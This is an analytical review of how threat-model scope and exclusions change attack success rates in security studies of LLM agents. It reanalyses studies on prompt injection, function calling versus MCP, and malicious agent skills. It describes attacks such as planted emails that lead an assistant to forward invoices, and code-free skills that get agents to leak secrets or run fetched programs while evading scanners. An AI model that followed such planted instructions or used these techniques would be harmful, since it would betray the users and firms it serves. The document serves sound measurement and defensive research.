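# Threat model scope in security research on LLM agents: what counts as an attack and how exclusions change the results

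## Threat models and attack success rates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or running code. Security researchers study how an outsider can use those actions to harm the people who rely on the agent. They usually summarize their findings as an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of trials.

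Both counts depend on decisions that researchers make before the first trial: which attackers to consider, which parts of the system to trust, and what counts as a successful trial. A threat model is a statement of these decisions. Its scope is the set of attacks, components and outcomes it includes, and an exclusion is anything it leaves out. Many studies of agents include only attacks that work through the meaning of text the model reads, and exclude operating-system flaws, malicious programs and computers the attacker already controls. These exclusions are often sensible, since nobody can test everything, but they can change the reported rate a great deal.

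### An email assistant and its attackers

An assistant might work in the mailbox of an employee in a firm's accounts department. It can read and search mail, open attachments, look up files on a shared drive, and write and send messages. The employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the agent then plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state, and repeats this cycle until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes keeping state over several turns part of its definition of an agent.

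To send an email, the model in this assistant produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness carries out the call. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds its permissions and approval rules. Here it stores the mailbox credentials, limits file searches to certain folders, and may require the employee's confirmation before a message goes to an address outside the firm. Any attack success rate that researchers measure depends a lot on whether that confirmation rule is switched on.

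Now suppose an outsider sends the employee an email that looks like a supplier's routine query but also contains instructions for the assistant, such as to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant follows these instructions when it reads the morning's mail, the invoices leave the firm. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a user's task. The outsider needs no account on the system. In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker types to the model as its user.

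To test this scenario in an experiment, researchers have to specify the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the invoices has a state-changing goal, which requires the agent to change something in an application or system, in this case by sending a message. If the attacker only wants the employee to read a false summary, such as one that gives new bank details for a supplier, the goal is answer-only, meaning the attacker only has to change what the agent tells the user.

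A threat model also needs to specify what the attacker knows and can do. The simplest attacker controls the text of one email and knows nothing about the assistant. A stronger one might know the exact wording of the assistant's standing instructions, or might watch how it responds, revise the email and send another. An attack is adaptive if it is revised in response to the target's behaviour or defence. Researchers can instead replay a fixed text unchanged. Dehghantanha also distinguishes attackers by position: an outsider who can only address the agent, someone who controls content it reads, a supply-chain attacker who tampers with a component it depends on, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service it uses. The sender of the supplier email controls content the agent reads, and results for that sender carry over poorly to the other positions, however many emails the researchers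 try.

Dehghantanha assumes the system has some baseline defences, including a degree of sandboxing (running programs in a sealed-off space), because an agent with none would be trivial to break. He also assumes a developer who means well but is not fully versed in security. The test also needs a judge, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. For the invoices, a program that checks the outbox is enough. For the false summary, a person or model has to read the summary and decide whether it is false enough to count as a success.

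### Semantic and conventional attacks

The planted email is a semantic attack, which works through the meaning of text the model reads and needs no software flaw. A conventional attack uses a flaw in code, configuration, network or operating system that would exist without a language model. For example, if the program that opens attachments has a bug that lets a crafted file run code, an attacker can exploit it whether a model or a person opens the file. Either kind of attack may end in a boundary bypass, an action that gets past an enforced limit such as a sandbox, a login or a permission rule. A semantic attack often doesn't need a bypass. The planted email, for instance, gets the assistant to send mail, which it already has permission to do.

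In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that engineers can repair these two weaknesses to very different degrees. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, the visitor can type fragments of SQL and make the database run them. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, and David C has met many security professionals who think it is. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing a recruitment tool's model to approve the CV for interview, and the model treats the line as an order.

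Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in how it can be fixed. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query (fixed wording with empty slots for the visitor's input) keeps them apart whatever the visitor types. A language model has no such division, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Engineers can train a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, mark off outside text or try to detect injected instructions, but David C sees these methods as adding a distinction that the technology inherently lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection.

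He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to use its privileges on their behalf. Developers can fix the classical version, but with an LLM, he says, they should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and limit the damage with ordinary deterministic code. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The email assistant would then lose access to the shared drive whenever it read mail from a stranger, which is safe but makes the assistant much less useful.

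This prediction about defences is hedged and unproven, but it does bear on measurement. A conventional flaw is usually either present or absent in a given software version, and an exploit for it tends to work until someone patches the flaw. A semantic attack more often succeeds on some runs and fails on others, so it is natural to report a success rate. A single average over both kinds of attack is harder to interpret.

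Many attacks are mixed chains, with steps of both kinds. In *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025) describe one that affects some web applications in which a model turns the user's request into an SQL query, so a malicious request can produce a malicious query. Parameterised queries are little help when the model writes the whole query; narrow permissions for the database account help more. Dehghantanha points to a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution (an outsider running programs on the machine) across 11 agent frameworks. These flaws are ordinary bugs that attackers often reach through prompt injection.

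Malware (malicious software) does not fit neatly into either the "semantic" or the "conventional" category, because those terms describe an attack's route, and malware can be either the means of entry or the result. Dehghantanha gives an example of each. In the first, a supply-chain attacker publishes a software package with hidden malicious functions, and the agent's operator installs it. The malware is the means of entry, and no model has to misread anything. In the second, a coding assistant reads a project's README file, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to download and run a program. Here the entry is semantic, and the malware is the result. Chu's survey excludes "malware authoring", a separate issue in which people use a model to write malicious programs for use against others.

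A statement that malware is out of scope is ambiguous because it could exclude malware as a means of entry or as an outcome. Suppose a planted email leads an assistant to save and run a malicious attachment. Researchers would keep this trial under the first reading but discard it under the second, even though the semantic attack worked as its author intended.

### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, Microsoft, January 2026) examines when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared. It focuses on jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt or to a model's settings that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. The paper opens with a medical example. If doctors measured survival after two years for a new treatment but after three years for the old one, nobody would accept a higher survival rate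 as evidence that the new treatment was better, however large the samples. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same fault in well-cited jailbreak studies.

Their remedy is to write out the threat model as a probabilistic object with three parts, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$:

- The success criterion $s$ is the true rule for which responses to a given request are undesirable. Researchers rarely have direct access to it, and use a judge $J$ in its place.
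- The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ describes the harmful requests that an attacker might want answered. The test set is a sample that stands in for it, sometimes badly: of ten requests that one published test set offers as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly was.
- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

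Once these are fixed, along with a rule for combining several attempts at one goal, the probability $\alpha$ that an attack succeeds is well defined, and a measured ASR is an estimate of it. Two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the two values of $\alpha$ are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own $\alpha$ properly (measurement validity).

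The judge is a common source of trouble for the second requirement. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. For one attempt per goal, the ASR that researchers should expect to see is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

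Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each with $\alpha = 50\%$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 60% and the other 46%. These figures imply that on the first system the judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. On the second system, these rates are 76% and 16%, which gives 0.46. The judge's errors alone produce the 14-point gap, and checking its overall accuracy would not reveal this.

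Real judges can disagree by far more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods against three open-weight chat models. One method translates the harmful request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% under a language model that follows written scoring criteria. The team point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but they also read the final responses this method drew from one of the models. Of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor a harmful answer.

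Repetition affects the first requirement, because it changes what $\alpha$ is. An ASR in this literature is normally a share of goals, not of attempts, and researchers often count a goal as met if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues note that at $p = 1\%$, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method was given 392 sampled responses per request and succeeded if the best one passed, while its rival was given only one. Over 392 responses, a 1% chance per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is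 better. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from one chat model, at a setting that makes its output very random. At least one response passed for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had reached 88% on that model, under a similar but not identical judge.

Applying the formula to an average success rate can give the wrong ASR when the chance of success varies between goals. With an average of 20% per attempt, ten attempts bring the ASR to 89% if every goal has a 20% chance, but leave it at 20% if the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. The average single-attempt rate therefore does not determine the rate after many attempts, even for a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker also violates the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. For the email assistant, $K$ is the number of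 emails the outsider can send before somebody notices, and the threat model should include that number.

All of this work concerns jailbreaks of chat models. Chouldechova and colleagues expect their ideas to apply to other kinds of adversarial testing, but applying the framework to agents extends it and requires adapting some of its parts. The goal becomes a pair, the user's task and the attacker's aim, rather than one harmful request. A planted email's chance of success may depend on whether the employee asks for a summary or for replies. Evaluators have to judge the whole record of tool calls and the state they leave behind, and the conditions have to include the harness, with its permissions and approval rules.

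The success criterion carries over to agents least well. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, sorts attacks by three attacker goals and acknowledges that these "share no common notion of success". Dehghantanha recommends that researchers score agents by fixed checks on tool requests, changed files and network traffic wherever possible, use an independent judge where only a model can do the scoring, and have people review a sample of the labels. Fixed checks work well for the stolen invoices but don't help with the false summary, so the judge-error formula probably matters most for agents when the attacker's goal affects only the agent's answer.

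### Four places where an exclusion acts

An exclusion can apply to successes, when an attack achieves something that the scoring rule does not count. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers who do this have narrowed $s$. For example, the assistant might have drafted the email with the invoices attached before the approval rule stopped it at the last step. Dehghantanha would label some outcomes "partial" and treat them as failures by default. He does not say whether the attack or the agent has failed, and the two readings move the rate in opposite directions.

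An exclusion can also remove trials from the calculation. *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports both "ASR-valid", which leaves out trials where the agent's output was invalid, and "ASR-all", which includes them. For example, if 100 hypothetical trials include 40 invalid outputs and 12 successful attacks, ASR-valid is 20% and ASR-all is 12%. ASR-all describes the agent as it stands, while ASR-valid may be a better estimate for a more competent agent with the same weakness. Removing whole categories of attack from the test set also reduces the number of trials, and it shifts $\mathcal{D}$.

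The remaining two places are both in the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. Researchers may limit what the attacker can do, for example by allowing only one email with no second try, or no way to write to the shared drive. They may also assume that certain components are safe. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts whose compromise would undermine everything else. For agents, Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and standing instructions, the software that isolates tools, and the store of passwords and keys. He leaves the compromise of commercial model providers out of scope, and Chu leaves out the physical security of hardware. The two kinds of condition overlap in practice, since barring the attacker from writing to the shared drive has much the same effect as assuming the drive is clean.

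If researchers ran trials and then left some out of the attack success rate, a reader with the full counts can add them back and recalculate the rate. This isn't possible when researchers assumed that the attacker lacked a capability or that a component could be trusted, because they never ran the trials that would have tested those assumptions.

Suppose researchers run 100 trials against the email assistant. Sixty are semantic attacks, of which 10% (6) succeed, and 40 are conventional attacks, of which 70% (28) succeed. The overall attack success rate is 34 out of 100, or 34%. If the researchers leave out the conventional trials, it is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If they keep those trials in the total but don't count their successes, it is 6 out of 100, or 6%. All three rates come from the same experiment, and each is a defensible answer to some question.

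The change can equally go the other way. Exchange the two success rates, so that the semantic attacks succeed 70% of the time and the conventional ones 10%. The combined figure is now 46 out of 100, and leaving out the conventional trials raises it to 42 out of 60, or 70%. In general, if a share $w$ of the trials is semantic, with success rate $a$, and the rest is conventional, with success rate $b$, then leaving out the conventional trials changes the ASR by

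$$a - \big(wa + (1-w)b\big) = (1-w)(a-b).$$

Excluding a group of attacks raises the measured success rate if that group succeeds less often than the rest, and lowers it if it succeeds more often. The change grows with the gap between the two groups' success rates and with the share of attacks excluded. A narrow scope therefore does not reliably indicate a flattering result. Researchers must also decide which group a mixed chain belongs to, and in a set of 60 trials, a few such decisions can change the rate by several percentage points.

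Published attack success rates usually differ in several of these respects. Ferrag and colleagues open their survey with a table of eight such rates from separate studies. Five of them appear below, along with what the attacker had to control in each case, according to the survey.

| Attack | Reported ASR | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive indirect prompt injection | at least 50% | content that a tool-using agent reads |
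| Graph of attacks with pruning | 92% | the prompt to a chat model |
| Active environment injection | 93% | elements of the environment of an agent on a phone |
| Retrieval poisoning | 90% | five texts in a database of millions |
| Composite backdoor | 100% | part of a model's training data |

Ferrag and colleagues call the rates alarmingly high and take them together as a sign of how vulnerable agents are. Each rate may well be accurate, but a higher rate does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack. The backdoor's 100% assumes an attacker who can tamper with training. The lowest figure in the column is for an attack that any stranger with the employee's address could attempt, and it is the minimum across eight defences that the attackers had adapted to. The 93% is a maximum, from the most favourable combination of weaknesses.

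*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) combines published ASRs through a normalised weighted sum, and cites sparse and heterogeneous reporting as the reason for not using regression. Normalising puts the numbers on one scale but does not remove the differences in attacker and success rule. ASRs can be hard to compare even within a single study. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 50 requests and the same three models throughout, but caution that their main results table does not compare the attacks under equal conditions because the attacks had different budgets.

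## Function calling and MCP: a study that tested prompt and software attacks together

The mix of attacks on the email assistant was hypothetical, but *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested a real one. It ran prompt attacks and software attacks against the same language models, connected to tools through either function calling or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and reported a success rate for each class of attack. Overall, attacks succeeded more often against function calling (73.5%) than against MCP (62.59%), but prompt attacks alone succeeded more often against MCP.

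### Two ways to connect a model to tools

In function calling, the developer's application is the harness, and it runs whichever tool the model selects. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model can respond with a tool call, whose arguments are usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. The application sends back the tool's output and receives either a final answer or another tool call. The tool descriptions go into the system message, alongside the developer's standing instructions. An optional strict mode forces the arguments to fit the developer's schema, which keeps out unexpected fields but doesn't check whether a value, such as a supplier's bank account number, is legitimate.

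MCP is an open standard that Anthropic launched in late 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source required. The application containing the model is called the host. Servers provide the tools, and they may run on the same machine as the host or belong to another company. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation to itself, and enforces permissions and consent. Servers should not be able to see into one another.

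The model does much the same work in function calling and MCP. It reads tool descriptions, picks a tool and reads the output. The two designs differ in where the tool runs. In the function-calling agents that Gasmi and colleagues built, every tool shared the agent's security context, while the MCP servers ran tools separately.

### Attack classes and the success rule

Gasmi and colleagues list seven places where an attacker could interfere with an agent: the system prompt, the user's prompt, the set of tools, the name of the chosen tool, its parameters, its output and the final response. They then define six kinds of attack. Direct and indirect prompt injection form the "LLM-centric" class. The other four are "system-centric":

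- JSON injection, which puts malformed or altered data into a tool call or its output
- denial of service, which exhausts the system's resources
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between the agent and its tools
- tool injection, which adds an unauthorised tool to the agent's set

These classes roughly match semantic and conventional attacks, but some cases fit badly. In the paper's banking example, an attacker alters a tool's output so that a failed identity check appears to have passed. This is a mixed chain, because intercepting the output is a conventional step but the attack then depends on the model treating the altered output as true. The paper's nine threat categories also overlap. Disclosure of sensitive data can result from tool injection or from either form of prompt injection, but the discussion of results groups it with the LLM-centric threats.

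The two classes also assume different attackers. A man-in-the-middle attacker already sits between the agent and its tools, while the sender of a planted email does not. If the man-in-the-middle attacker changes the recipient of a payment after the model has chosen it, the model cannot refuse the change. Some of the system-centric success rate may therefore reflect the access the attacker started with under the threat model.

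The scenarios have three levels of complexity. Simple attacks (40%) use one technique in one place. Composed attacks (30%) combine techniques, such as a prompt injection that gets the agent to relax its checks, followed by altered parameters. Chained attacks (30%) follow the agent's work from input to response, and each stage begins only if the previous one succeeded. Many composed and chained attacks presumably include steps from both classes, but the paper gives no rule for assigning these attacks to one class.

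The study covers 3,250 scenarios and seven models, including OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Claude Haiku. The team hosted the models on Azure and AWS, kept the default configurations and added no extra security. They ran each scenario three times. It is unclear whether each scenario is counted once in the 3,250 or once for every model and design.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the outcomes. Human experts checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.84), but as the example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed, good overall agreement can hide errors that differ between two systems. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped to write the scenarios. The larger problem is that the paper defines success only as "successful exploitation". It describes prompt injections that altered the agent's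 instructions about half the time but often produced no harmful tool call, and it is unclear how the judge scored those.

### Counting one class at a time

The recalculation by class needs no trial counts, because Gasmi and colleagues give the success rate for each class directly.

| Attacks counted | Function calling | MCP | Design with the higher ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | 73.5% | 62.59% | Function calling, by 10.9 points |
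| LLM-centric only | 59% | 68.28% | MCP, by 9.3 points |
| System-centric only | 87.98% | 57% | Function calling, by 31.0 points |

Leaving out the system-centric attacks makes function calling look safer, lowering its rate by 14.5 points, but makes MCP look more dangerous, raising its rate by 5.7 points.

The combined figures are harder to interpret. Each is, to within rounding, the plain average of the two class rates: $(59 + 87.98)/2 = 73.49$ and $(68.28 + 57)/2 = 62.64$. Either the two classes had equal numbers of trials, or the team averaged two averages. Nothing suggests that real attackers divide their efforts equally, and the ranking depends on how they do. If a share $w$ of attacks is LLM-centric and the class rates stay fixed, function calling's rate exceeds MCP's by

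$$(1-w)(87.98-57) - w(68.28-59) = 30.98 - 40.26w$$

percentage points. This reaches zero at $w \approx 0.77$. A firm whose likely attackers can do little except send it text would, on these numbers, have reason to prefer function calling.

The two cloud providers show the same pattern within function calling. Azure had a lower LLM-centric rate than AWS (55.42% against 63%) and a higher system-centric rate (92.27% against 84.76%), and both came to about 74% overall. Gasmi and colleagues explain that Azure gave no access to the system role, which removed some routes for prompt injection, and that attackers therefore shifted to the tools. But the scenarios were prepared in advance and were identical across deployments, so attackers could not change their approach. The paper's table of vulnerabilities also lists system-level prompt injection as confirmed on Azure and absent on AWS, the opposite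 of what we would expect if this explanation were right. The providers probably also hosted different families of models, which could account for some of the gap.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) independently supports the LLM-centric ordering. It concentrates on prompt injection and related attacks, and reports an overall ASR of 52.8% for agents using MCP and 26.4% for agents with other tool connections. For indirect injection alone, the rates are 47.8% and 31.2%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which recounts the same comparison, reports that it covered 847 scenarios on three models and limits the results to the agents and configurations tested. This comparison alone suggests that MCP is the weaker design, while the headline figures from Gasmi and colleagues suggest the opposite. Differences in scope could explain much of that disagreement, though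 the agents and tests also differed.

*Breaking the Protocol* also includes attacks through sampling, a feature that lets an MCP server ask the host's model to generate text. These attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time and have no counterpart in the other agents. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) makes the related point that earlier benchmarks, including InjecAgent, test only function calling and so can't capture weaknesses specific to MCP. Gasmi and colleagues implemented every scenario identically on both designs, which makes the comparison fair for shared attacks but excludes any attack that only one design permits. Their 68.28% may therefore understate MCP's exposure.

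### Simple, composed and chained attacks

Composed attacks succeeded more often than simple ones against function calling (70% versus 56%), but less often against MCP (51.32% versus 60%). Gasmi and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop under MCP to its separation of client and server, which forces an attacker to compromise several components one after another. However, when they compare their results with earlier benchmarks, they give different rates for simple attacks, 45.3% for function calling and 38.7% for MCP. By these rates function calling is the weaker design against simple attacks, whereas by the first set it is MCP, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

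The longest chains, with five steps, succeeded 91–96% of the time. On Azure, function calling went from 35% with one step to 95% with five; on AWS, MCP went from 51% to 91%. The increase is odd, because the paper's own formula for a chain multiplies the chances of success at each stage:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\Gamma_{\text{chain}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\alpha_i \mid \sigma_{i-1}),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attack at stage $i$ and $\sigma_{i-1}$ is the state that the previous stages left behind. Under this rule, adding a stage to a given chain can never raise its success rate. A five-stage chain that works 95% of the time needs stages that each work about 99% of the time, when single steps on the same deployment worked 35% of the time. Earlier stages could make later ones nearly certain, but the first stage has no such help. Perhaps the long chains opened with much easier attacks. Or perhaps the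 judge passed a chain when only part of it had worked, which would turn extra stages into extra attempts: five independent attempts at 35% give at least one success 88% of the time. The claim that long chains are the most dangerous attacks depends on which of these happened.

The complexity figures don't match the overall rates either. Weighting them 40/30/30, and assuming every chained attack succeeded at the maximum rate of 96%, gives 72.2% for function calling and 68.2% for MCP, compared with the reported 73.5% and 62.59%. If shorter chains succeeded less often, MCP's figure could fall to the reported rate, but function calling's would move further from it. Readers would need the number of trials and successes for each combination of design, class and complexity, along with the class assigned to each mixed chain, to resolve this. These counts would also allow confidence intervals on the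 differences in the table.

### Denial of service at 0%

Simple denial-of-service attacks, which try to tie up the agent with enormous outputs, computationally heavy queries or endless loops, never succeeded on any deployment. Gasmi and colleagues say that the cloud providers' safeguards intercepted them, but cite another paper for this rather than logs from their own runs. If they are right, these trials tested the providers' defences much more than the agent.

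If denial of service makes up a share $d$ of the trials and always fails, while the other attacks succeed at rate $r$, the average success rate is $(1-d)r$. The paper reports success rates of around 50% for most kinds of simple attack. If all six kinds had equal numbers of trials, with denial of service at zero and the other five at 50%, the average would be 41.7%. Excluding denial of service would raise it to 50%. Within the system-centric class, where denial of service is one of four kinds, including it would lower the average from 50% to 37.5%. The LLM-centric rate would not change. Blocked trials can therefore make conventional attacks look weaker relative to semantic ones, even if the agent is not particularly resistant to them.

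The paper does not give the number of denial-of-service trials, so the size of the effect in this study is unknown. The zeros also don't explain the two conflicting sets of rates for simple attacks. If only one set included them, denial of service would have to make up 19% of the trials to lower function calling from 56% to 45.3%, but 36% to lower MCP from 60% to 38.7%. Both designs faced the same scenarios, so these shares should be equal.

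Whether blocked trials belong in the average depends on who will use it. A firm that runs its agent on the same cloud service gets the same safeguards, so a blocked attack is a real failure by the attacker. A firm that hosts the model itself may have no equivalent safeguards, in which case the zeros from blocked trials give it no information about its risk. This study's purpose was to compare function calling with MCP, and for that it would be better to leave the blocked trials out of the average and report their number next to it. If both designs have the same share $d$ of blocked trials, including them doesn't change which design has the higher average, but it shrinks the gap to $(1-d)$ times its size.

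The paper can already mark such trials because it reports a refusal rate (the share of attacks that the agent itself declined) alongside ASR, and it takes low scores on both as a sign that some other barrier stopped the attack. The 0% also applies to only one route. When the team delivered denial of service through a prompt injection, some attacks got past the provider's safeguards, although the paper gives no separate success rate for them.

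### Changes to the models and to MCP

The models in the study all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and OpenAI now uses GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in its function-calling examples. The evidence for the study's findings about models is also weak. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models are easier to exploit, but the highest success rates they cite are for Claude 3.5 (75%) and GPT-4.1 (72%), neither of which is on their list of reasoning models. They acknowledge that seven models from two cloud providers are a limited sample and that the results may not carry over to agents running outside the cloud.

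Gasmi and colleagues attribute MCP's high LLM-centric rate partly to persistent sessions, in which the protocol carries context from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the version released on 28 July 2026 removed these sessions and tightened authorisation. However, the host still keeps the conversation and the model still reads whatever the servers return, so planted instructions can reach the model much as before. The study didn't compare MCP with and without persistent sessions, so its 68.28% figure doesn't show how much removing them would help.

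## Malicious skills and malware: attacks without code, and code as the result

A skill is a folder of instructions that shows an agent how to do a particular kind of task. It contains a main text file, usually named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. According to *PhantomSkill* (2026), agents usually see only a skill's name and description at first, and read the rest when a task calls for it. Anyone can publish a skill on an open marketplace such as ClawHub, and some publishers are attackers. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) cite a survey that confirmed 157 of 98,380 published skills as malicious.

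Skills make it hard to separate semantic attacks from conventional ones, because one download can contain both text for the model and code for the computer. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that an attacker can put malicious content in the description, where it affects which skill the agent picks, or in the instructions or scripts. Whether a threat model excludes malware as a means of entry or as an outcome therefore changes which results it would remove from each of three recent studies.

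### Skills that contain no code

In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested skills whose files contain only natural language. The attacker writes what they want done as instructions that read like company compliance rules. A user then asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent changes to a project. The agent loads the skill, treats the rules as part of the job, and writes a program that satisfies them. This program is the first harmful code to appear on the victim's machine, and the agent runs it with the permissions it already has.

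The team pursued two goals, stealing the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and remote code execution, in which the agent's program fetches and runs a second program from the attacker. For each goal they wrote six skills and paired each with 50 ordinary tasks, giving 300 trials per combination of model and agent. The agents were OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A theft counted in full only if the attacker's server received the exact secrets, and a code execution only if monitoring confirmed that the fetched program had run.

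| Model | Goal | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Full theft | 65.00% | 43.67% | 77.67% | 62.11% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Code execution | 39.67% | 5.33% | 46.67% | 30.56% |
| GLM-5 | Full theft | 56.67% | 37.67% | 63.00% | 52.45% |
| GLM-5 | Code execution | 52.30% | 2.67% | 22.67% | 25.88% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Full theft | 28.00% | 42.00% | 38.00% | 36.00% |
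| MiniMax-M2.7 | Code execution | 67.33% | 64.33% | 61.67% | 64.44% |

The paper's introduction gives 30.56% as the lowest average for code execution, but GLM-5's 25.88% is lower. Each rate also comes from only six skills, so it is less certain than a rate from 300 independent trials.

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that more capable and more heavily safety-trained models are easier to hijack because they follow complicated rules more faithfully. They call this the "Alignment-Security Paradox". Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 mini had the highest rate of full theft. But its rate of code execution was less than half of MiniMax-M2.7's, and the theft ranking depends on what counts as success. In many trials, the agent contacted the attacker's server but sent harmless or incomplete data, which the team recorded separately as partial leakage. If these trials are counted with the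 full thefts, MiniMax-M2.7 moves from the lowest rate to the highest, at 84.6%, against 82.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 76.8% for GLM-5. In the example the paper examines, the agent misunderstood which data the skill required. Some of MiniMax-M2.7's apparent resistance may therefore be incompetence, and three models are too few to establish a paradox.

The attack gets past scanners because they examine the skill before the agent has written anything. Of the two scanners tested, SkillScan matches patterns in code and text, such as functions that run commands or phrases typical of prompt injection, and LLM Guard uses classifiers to look for things like embedded code and exposed passwords. Neither predicts what an agent would do if it followed the instructions. Both detected 0% of the payload-less skills, but did much better on two earlier attacks that include code. SkillScan caught 62.00% and LLM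 Guard 96.00% of skills made with *SkillJect* (2026), which hides code in a helper script. For DDIPE, which embeds code in the skill's documentation, SkillScan caught 91.61% and LLM Guard 99.81%.

The 0% detection rate is convincing evidence that such skills can evade these scanners, but weaker evidence of how often they would. The study began with only twelve skills, and if the base figure rests on those, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 22% (at 95% confidence). The team also required evasion by design, counting an attack as successful only if its scanner score was below the alarm threshold. When they used another model to rewrite failed skills automatically, code-like wording reappeared in some intermediate versions, and LLM Guard flagged up to a third of them. The final versions again went undetected.

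Liu and colleagues exclude "traditional malware droppers", programs that install malware, because they say scanners already intercept them. Their results only partly support this, since SkillScan missed 38% of the SkillJect skills. *PhantomSkill* also describes a way to rewrite malicious scripts so that they are hard to recognise as malware even on inspection. The exclusion covers only what the attacker puts in the skill. In the code-execution trials, the agent writes a program that downloads and runs another one, which is roughly what a dropper does.

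They also leave out unpatched operating-system flaws that would give an attacker extra privileges. This exclusion probably has little effect on the reported rates, because both goals need only the permissions the agent already has.

### Starting after the installation

All these success rates assume that the victim has already installed the skill and the agent has loaded it. Liu and colleagues defend this starting point by noting that open marketplaces don't require anyone to review what a skill's text means, and that getting people to install a skill is a separate research problem. Both points are fair, but readers need to know that the 77.67% is a conditional rate. For a single task, an end-to-end rate would be

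$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{listed})\cdot P(\text{loaded}\mid\text{listed})\cdot P(\text{harm}\mid\text{loaded}),$$

where "listed" means that the skill gets past the marketplace's checks, and "loaded" means that a user installs it or an agent selects it, and the agent then reads it. The study measured the last factor, and its scanner tests say something about the first. Even the last factor might be lower in a company, where firewalls or monitoring software could stop the agent's program from contacting an unknown server. The tests had no such protections, as the team acknowledge.

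*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the middle factor and makes the opposite exclusion. The attacker copies a published skill, rewrites its name and description to make it more attractive to agents, and publishes the result. An attack succeeds if the agent retrieves and then selects this skill, and any harm after that is out of scope. Without defences, the average success rate was 74.24% across four collections of skills and two agents. Wen and colleagues call their attack end-to-end, but it ends when the agent selects the skill, which is where the payload-less attack begins.

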